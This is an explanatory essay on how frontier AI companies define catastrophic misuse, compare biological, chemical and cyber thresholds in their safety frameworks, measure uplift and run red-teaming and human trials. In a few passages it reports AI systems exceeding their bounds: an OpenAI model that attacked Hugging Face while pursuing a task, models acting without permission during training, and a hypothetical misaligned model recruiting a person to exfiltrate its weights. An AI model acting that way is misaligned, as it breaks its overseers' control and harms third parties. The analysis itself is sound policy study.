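# How frontier AI companies describe catastrophic misuse and build safety and threat-analysis teams

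## What counts as catastrophic misuse of an AI system?

Catastrophic misuse of an AI system means people deliberately using it to cause harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. The systems at issue are general-purpose models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, called frontier models. These companies' public warnings about misuse mostly concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The abbreviation CBRN-E adds explosives.

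Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can both want to know how a disease spreads, and a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is much weaker than finding that the models can provide it. The first large attack of this kind is still hypothetical, and the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, contains nine predictions about how it might happen.

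### Misuse, accidents and systems that act on their own

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort the ways an AI system could do severe harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets help with attacks on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against what its developer intended. In mistakes, nobody means any harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The paper treats structural risks as a separate group. These arise between many people, organisations and systems, and no single fix would have prevented the harm.

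Companies separate misuse from harm that no person intended because the remedies differ. A company can check who its customers are and ban the dangerous ones, but that does nothing about a model that goes wrong inside the company's own test environment. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the model targeted the platform while trying to complete a task. A criminal could have used the same model to do the same damage, which would have been misuse, but this attack was not misuse because no person wanted the break-in.

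Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of the model. In most cases, though, we can tell whether a person wanted the harm.

### How large is catastrophic?

Most people who misuse AI systems run scams, send spam or make fake images, all much smaller in scale than a mass-casualty attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI-assisted crime of this sort under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, so scale, rather than the kind of intent, separates them. Two documents quantify that scale.

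California's governor signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The text in the AI legislation database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold during drafting; an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis put it at more than 100 people.

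The second is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), referred only to "many individuals" and to economic damage of the same order.

On the lowest possible reading, OpenAI's threshold is 2,000 people or $200 billion, which is 40 times California's in people and 200 times in money. The money gap is somewhat smaller in practice, because OpenAI counts economic damage, which includes lost business, while California counts only property damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

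OpenAI would not necessarily ignore such an attack. The company explains in a footnote that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion. But "catastrophic" in a statute and "severe" in a company document are not interchangeable, and OpenAI uses both. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties and uses a floor of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion. OpenAI warns there that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". The Preparedness Framework's April 2025 wording may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting it, though the company was still applying it to a new model in September.

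The conditions attached to the numerical thresholds matter about as much as the thresholds themselves. California counts only harm from "a single incident", which excludes a wave of scams that takes a billion dollars from a million victims. OpenAI's criteria have a similar effect, because it closely tracks only capabilities whose harms are immediate or impossible to remedy. Both also exclude harm that people could have done anyway. California exempts information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, and OpenAI requires that the outcome be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

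The definition in the California text covers help with a CBRN weapon whether or not a person directs the model, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, this excludes an attack on a hospital network in which a gang directs the model step by step, regardless of how many patients die. The cybersecurity category in OpenAI's framework covers both models that help people attack and models that attack alone.

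### Uplift

Both exclusions rest on a comparison with what a person could do without the model. The usual word for this is uplift: how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = performance with the AI system ÷ performance without it

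A ratio of 1 means the system gave no help, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare a test scored by accuracy with one scored by speed.

Uplift can also be measured as a difference, which can give a very different impression from a ratio. Suppose 1% of people who attempt some harmful task succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and 3% succeed with an AI system. The ratio is three and the difference is two percentage points. A company that wants to raise alarm can truthfully report that its model triples the chance of success, and a company that wants to reassure can truthfully report a rise of two percentage points, with 97 people in 100 still failing.

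In a second invented task, success rises from 40% to 60%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is ten times as large as in the first. Over a thousand attempts, that means 20 more successes in the first case and 200 more in the second. Which increase is worse depends on what each success does. Twenty more successes would be a disaster if each produced a weapon that kills thousands, while 200 more successful phishing emails would do little harm by comparison.

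The ratio also breaks down when nobody succeeds without help, because it then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the infinite result as a warning that the system has made possible something that was impossible before. That seems right if the true baseline is zero, but a small study can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a very low one. Suppose 50 people work without the AI system and their true success rate is 1%. There is about a 60% chance that none of them succeeds. A single success in the group with the AI system would then trigger this warning, even if the system only triples the odds. The researchers want much larger studies, and give the example of one large enough to reliably detect a fivefold effect, but even that could miss the tripling in this hypothetical case. To interpret an uplift figure, readers need both success rates and the number of people in each group.

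They also need to know the baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another company's baseline as "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If "existing tools" comes to include last year's chatbots, each new model may add little help beyond the one before while the total help keeps growing, a problem that a fixed baseline year avoids.

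The organisations also disagree about what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI institute reserves it for bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic applies it to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next.

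### Who gets the help

A model can give a large uplift to one person and none to another, so a claim about uplift means little unless it specifies the user. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the example of a low-skilled lone actor with few resources. The right test for that person may be whether they finish the work at all with poor materials and no new equipment. That test would not reveal any uplift for a trained scientist, who would probably finish without the model.

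Companies worry about novices because there are so many of them. If a lack of knowledge is what holds novices back, a model that supplies it would sharply increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. It is unclear how far knowledge is the obstacle, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrain novices. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more expertise than the word suggests.

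Trained scientists are far fewer than novices and already know most of what a textbook could tell them. The fear is that a model could help an expert produce something worse than any known weapon. OpenAI therefore assigns a higher level of concern to helping experts with new threats than to helping novices with known ones.

A state weapons programme already has experts, laboratories and money, so a model's explanations probably add little to what its staff know. This is clearest for nuclear weapons. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that much of the information is classified and that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, so talking to a model does not remove the main obstacles. Cyberattacks are different because the work is done entirely on computers, and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

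### The working vocabulary

A company that takes catastrophic misuse seriously starts with a *threat model*, a written account of who might cause a harm, how they would do it, and at which step an AI system would help. "Terrorists might use AI" is not a threat model because it is too vague to test.

The company derives a *capability threshold* from the threat model. This is the level of dangerous capability at which the company's own rules require stronger protection. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A company's *safety framework* is its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A *system card* is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing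 its safety tests and their results.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop or limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, classifiers, limits on who gets access, and account bans. A *classifier* is an automatic filter that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers. Many classifiers estimate the probability that an exchange is harmful, and someone at the company chooses the cut-off for acting on it. A lower cut-off lets fewer attackers through but also blocks more legitimate users, such as biology students.

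*Red teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it do harm, as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the testers unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder than an employee. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually end once the system produces harmful text. Testing whether anyone could act on that text requires an uplift study with human participants.

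### The companies, and the path from claim to investigation

California's law covers roughly five to eight companies, by the estimate in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, which names the first five of these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has released many of its models for anyone to download and alter.
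- Microsoft builds models and also sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service, Azure.
- Amazon does much the same through Amazon Web Services.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok.

Meta has often released its models openly, which makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and account bans cannot stop someone who runs the model on their own machine.

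When a frontier AI company announces that a model might help someone build a weapon, it should base that claim on evidence from tests of the model or trials with people. A central team may gather this evidence and assess every catastrophic risk, or the company may assign each risk to a different existing team. Senior people then decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Once the public is using the model, classifiers flag suspicious exchanges, and enforcement analysts review them and decide whether they break the company's rules. The worst cases go to a threat intelligence team, which looks for the people misusing the company's systems, traces them and tries to disrupt what they are doing.

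## What do the companies say their models could help people do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their best models might help people with modest technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI has gone further on cyberattacks. It says its Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The companies make such claims in several kinds of document, some of which commit them to more than others.

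A safety framework mostly describes what a company would do if a model reached a certain capability. OpenAI defines the point at which a model could help a novice create a biological threat without claiming that any model can do so. Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had nine versions since September 2023, five of which took effect in 2026.

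A system card contains claims about one named model, so it is a better guide to what a company believes about a product it is selling. Every three to six months, Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report in which it has to explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks.

Executives' essays and testimony are mostly forecasts. Lying to the US Congress is a crime, but a wrong forecast is not a lie, and executives don't have to act if their forecasts come true.

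### The thresholds side by side

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Anthropic calls its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Company and level | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | No threshold, only a research category | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
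| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | No threshold | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold | No threshold |
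| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Same level as biological and chemical | No tracked level |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Same level as biological and chemical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

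OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds both concern people with only basic training. OpenAI's is met once a novice can create a known threat, while Anthropic's also requires that the novice could deploy it and that the weapon could do catastrophic damage. A model that helped someone make a small amount of a known poison, but not spread it, might count as High without reaching CB-1.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables just one expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous natural agents, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. It also reaches Critical if it can run the whole production cycle for a biological threat itself, even if the threat is not new. Anthropic's threshold involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to replace a kind of specialist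 of whom there are perhaps only hundreds, from design to dissemination, and the resulting weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A model can therefore reach the critical level by making a terrible attack slightly more likely or a lesser one much more likely. This definition captures what people care about, but nobody can tell from it what a model would have to do in a test. Google DeepMind has no separate CBRN level for models that help experts invent new weapons.

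Each company leaves something out. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with persuasion. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research category, for which it develops threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. It also prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses the biological results for both. A statement that a model is High in "biological and chemical" capability may therefore rest mainly on biological tests.

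Anthropic's table has no row for nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, although the company was recruiting analysts for both in 2026. Without a row for cyberattacks, outsiders have no published threshold for judging whether a Claude model's hacking ability calls for stronger protection under the policy. Google DeepMind counts harmful manipulation as a misuse risk with its own critical level, though it calls that level exploratory.

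Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. Meta's February version covered cyber, chemical and biological threats but not nuclear ones. Its top level applied to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. That test is hard to meet, because a model could fail it if a rival model or another tool also enabled the scenario. Microsoft and Amazon each covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattacks. In August, xAI instead set a limit on how often its model could answer prohibited questions, at fewer than one in 20. That limit applies to the model with its safeguards on, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

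Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute that develops its own models, published a framework with the safety consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers biological, chemical and cyber threats. It sets "red lines" that models should not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

### The baseline and the competition

The companies' baselines for uplift are more alike than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind compares what people could do with a model to what they could do without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. Anthropic's CB-2 uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as its baseline. This is a somewhat easier standard for the company, because anything the 2023 models could already do doesn't count as uplift.

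Competitors become relevant later, when a company decides whether a dangerous capability is acceptable. Google DeepMind will consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. If so, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

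Anthropic has tried to address this by reporting the total risk as well as its own share. If the company justifies a release largely by pointing to competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. But the same policy also lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

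### OpenAI's planned rewrite

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change OpenAI announced in August as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used a milder word, promising to "evolve" the framework so that it would bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment.

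In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. By 18 November, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

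Most of this concerns models that act without permission during training. None of these announcements redefines when a model helps a person make a weapon, and the biological thresholds could well stay the same after the rewrite.

### "Reached", "treated as" and "cannot rule out"

When a company says a model has reached a threshold, it is claiming to have positive evidence of the capability. When it says it "cannot rule out" the capability, it means its evidence is too limited to exclude it. When it says a model is "treated as" High, it means it gives the model the protections of a High model, although the model may not have the capability.

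Companies use this vocabulary because their tests are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that badly fails an exam on laboratory problems in virology probably can't guide a novice through the work. A model that gets nearly everything right knows the answers, but a novice using it might still fail at the bench. OpenAI says some of its own evaluations can help rule a capability out but can't establish that a model has it. As models get better at the exams, a company loses the ability to rule out a dangerous capability well before it can prove that the model has it.

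OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it. The policy is sensible when a mistake could kill thousands of people. It also makes headlines hard to interpret, since "OpenAI treats model as High risk for bioweapons" could describe a model that would be of little use to a terrorist.

Astra went through the stages in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September it said that Astra "meets" the threshold. Between those dates, Astra was tested against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

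Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a model at the High level before releasing it to the public. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI announced a narrower pause, which covered only internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Some training that did meet them continued.

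OpenAI could defend this by arguing that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model is Critical, and that the duty to halt ends as soon as the company has specified suitable safeguards. The first argument fits badly with its practice of treating uncertain models as though they had crossed the threshold. The second is fair on the wording, but the wording requires little, because OpenAI itself writes the specification and judges whether it is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, notes that the framework also does not discuss the details of the capability tests.

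Anthropic's original policy had stricter conditional rules. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, the company was supposed to introduce a new and stricter set of safeguards, as Anthropic recalls in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the current policy, a model at CB-1 gets at least the protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include classifiers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and security against theft.

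A model at CB-2 gets protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses, and Anthropic promises to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to an attack. Anthropic puts the much harder requirements, such as safeguards that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat, in the industry-wide column, which it does not promise to meet alone. Crossing CB-2 would therefore require less of the company than the definition suggests.

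### How the wording changed

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Two months later, it expected its upcoming models to reach its "High" capability level in biology. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) quotes the company's concern about novices recreating known threats and skilled people making new weapons.

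In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having High capability in biology as a precaution. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In May, Anthropic had similarly applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

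OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and seven months later it called one Critical. The move to Critical rested on a positive finding that the model had reached the threshold. Such findings are easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can check whether a model can break into a real browser, but they won't check a biological threshold by letting a novice make a pathogen.

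Anthropic's wording became firmer in 2026, going well beyond saying that it could not rule the capability out. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, records the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview as "CB-1 threshold likely crossed". The company's reason was that the model gave specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is slightly odd, because the threshold concerns people with basic training, and saving an expert time does not show that a beginner could complete the work.

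In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. These statements can both be true, because a model might save a well-funded team months of work and still be unable to replace the rare specialist the team needs for a new weapon.

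However, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before, in what it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text, which took effect on 26 May, requires the model to be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists.

The change seems to be more than that. Significant help for well-resourced actors sounds close to the old threshold but is well below the new one. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on whether it could help with new weapons or only known ones, which the sentence about uplift doesn't specify. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to keep a model below it. A vague threshold becomes a problem when a model gets near it, so an honest company would also want to clarify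 the definition around then. But the June finding of "CB-2 not crossed" is based on a different test from the one used in assessments before May.

In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

### Amodei's argument about biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the broadest version of the biological warning. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI systems might supply the knowledge that most people lack and would need to carry out a large biological attack. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained why he considers biological attacks the worst form of misuse.

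Mass killing takes both motive and ability. Amodei thinks few people have both, in part because someone who can finish a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a stable life and much to lose. A capable AI system could give an angry person with no training the skills of an expert. He worries most about biology because a biological attack could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against.

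He thinks the risk, "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", amounts to a serious chance of an attack with millions of casualties. Axios' *Help wanted* quotes a passage in which he says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on one unknown number. Let n be the number of people who could attempt an attack with a model's help, t the number of years, and p the chance that any one of them carries out a major attack in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about

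1 − e^(−n × t × p)

If five million people each have a probability p of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack over three years is about 1.5% when p is one in a billion, 14% when p is one in 100 million, and 78% when p is one in ten million. All three values of p seem tiny, and I know of no data that could show which is closest to the truth. Amodei is right that tiny individual risks can add up to a serious one, but this calculation doesn't show that they will.

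The calculation also assumes that people fail for unrelated reasons. If nearly all of them would get stuck at the same step, such as obtaining materials or mastering delicate laboratory work that no chatbot can teach, increasing the number of people from one million to ten million adds little risk.

The value of n also depends on developers other than Anthropic. Strong safeguards on Claude keep the number of people who can misuse it low, but an equally capable model that anyone can download would still raise n. The essay's argument therefore applies most strongly to the least protected model at a given level of capability, whoever makes it.

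Statements by Anthropic's competitors also support ranking biology above cyberattacks. OpenAI warns that a worst-case new pathogen could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards against it. Google DeepMind says some CBRN threats are difficult to defend against, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to help against cyberattacks. OpenAI's firmest evidence of capability is for cyberattacks, though the companies think biological threats could kill more people.

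The period covered by Amodei's 2023 forecast to the Senate has also ended. By mid-2026 his company, Anthropic, believed that one of its models had probably crossed the threshold for helping novices. That fits his forecast, but both the forecast and the assessment came from Anthropic.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say that when a company warns that its model is dangerous, it is also advertising how powerful the model is. Axios reports that Anthropic has drawn more criticism than any other AI company for being too "doomsday". Critics also say that fear helps large companies get rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using alarm to shape the law in its favour.

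In March 2025, after its tests showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at assisting with parts of bioweapons development, Anthropic wrote to the White House to urge immediate action on AI security. The letter shows that Anthropic uses its test results to press for policy, but it would also do this if it believed them. Jackson remarks that OpenAI published its biology warning of June 2025 one day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but the timing shows very little.

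Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, because such a law would be a poor way to do that. But Anthropic may still benefit in other ways, for instance by looking like the responsible supplier to cautious customers.

Anthropic's hiring has drawn attention for job titles about nuclear and explosive weapons. A spokesperson told Axios that the company names the exact harm in the titles because it needs to recruit the right specialists, and that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its models and strengthen its defences before release.

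The money a company spends or gives up is better evidence of whether it believes its warnings than guesses about its motives, since a company that only wanted publicity would prefer warnings that cost nothing. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which customers would presumably pay for. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These claims come from OpenAI, and much of the expense is for controlling models that act on their own. Still, these measures are hard to explain if the company thinks its warnings are empty.

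Companies don't always claim the most frightening threshold they can, although the marketing theory also predicts that they will. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. Google DeepMind issued the April 2026 version of its framework without a press release, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out.

The warnings could still be wrong. A sincere company can overestimate its own product, and by saying it "cannot rule out" a danger, it can raise alarm with little evidence. But a company can also profit from a correct warning, so we can't tell from its sales pitch or lobbying whether a novice could use one of these models to build a weapon. Finding out requires tests, preferably ones that outsiders can check.

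## What evidence stands behind those statements?

The companies test stand-ins for a real weapons attempt, such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory exercises, and use the results to draw conclusions about real attacks. Some tests require a larger inference than others. Scoring well on an exam is very different from carrying out a mass-casualty attack, while breaking into a simulated company network is fairly similar to breaking into a real one.

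### Exam questions and other desk work

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1%.

Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Its predecessors Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored 59% and 55%. But Anthropic had recently updated the way it runs the test, and under the old method Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, by 59% to 56%, so a gap of three or four points doesn't show which model is more dangerous.

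Most other tests of this kind provide weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice biology tests.

Anthropic also runs two longer tests, in which a model has to design, on paper, the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally weaker model, had scored 0.81 and 0.94, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its system card. Either the models have stopped improving at this work or the tests no longer measure it. Anthropic plans to drop another automated test, on DNA design, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

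All of these tests leave out the user. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner might not know enough to ask them or to spot a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people using AI models, rather than the models alone. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a desk, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

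The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the researchers describe the novices as having ample time. The study was also small, with ten people answering the written questions and 47 doing the coding tasks. Still, an interval that starts at 2.63 is hard to dismiss. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many novices would have scored higher if they had copied the models' answers.

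So AI models help beginners a great deal with biology problems on paper, but the study doesn't test whether those beginners could use the answers in a laboratory.

### What experts think of the help

In expert red teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 (no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert).

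The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. These are opinions from a handful of people, and the chemists' disagreement covers most of the scale. Without a control group, each expert also has to guess how far someone would have got without the model.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than their scores. Reviewers found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model reassured users that practical obstacles were not a problem, then readily changed its plan when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while other users carried them forward. An expert's rating may therefore overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

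A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but it also found "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added an exercise on defence. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from the specialist teams, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

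This result fits least well with Anthropic's judgment that the model falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, but bases its judgment on the model's other weaknesses, including poor strategic judgment, a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. That case is reasonable, and five teams are too few to overturn it, but the margin below the threshold seems to be getting thin. In June, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the earlier system card, Anthropic called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

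### Written planning trials

Unlike red teaming, a planning trial has a control group. Some participants use the model to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, others write one without it, and graders who know the subject check the plans for mistakes.

The best-known example is the human uplift trial Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card in May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

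Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the internet-only group. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference. The Claude 4 trial was one reason Anthropic applied its stronger ASL-3 protections.

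A plan can improve a lot and still be useless, because one critical mistake is enough to make it fail. In a later virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol (see *Section 2*). Participants using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so some of the difference between models is probably noise.

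Anthropic acknowledges that even a flawless plan would not supply the materials, the laboratory work or the persistence to continue after setbacks. These trials are good evidence that a model helps people write better plans, but weak evidence about how many of those people could carry one out.

Anthropic does not run an uplift trial for every model. It says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The human-run results in the September card come from the red teaming and the crop exercise, neither of which included a comparison group with only internet access.

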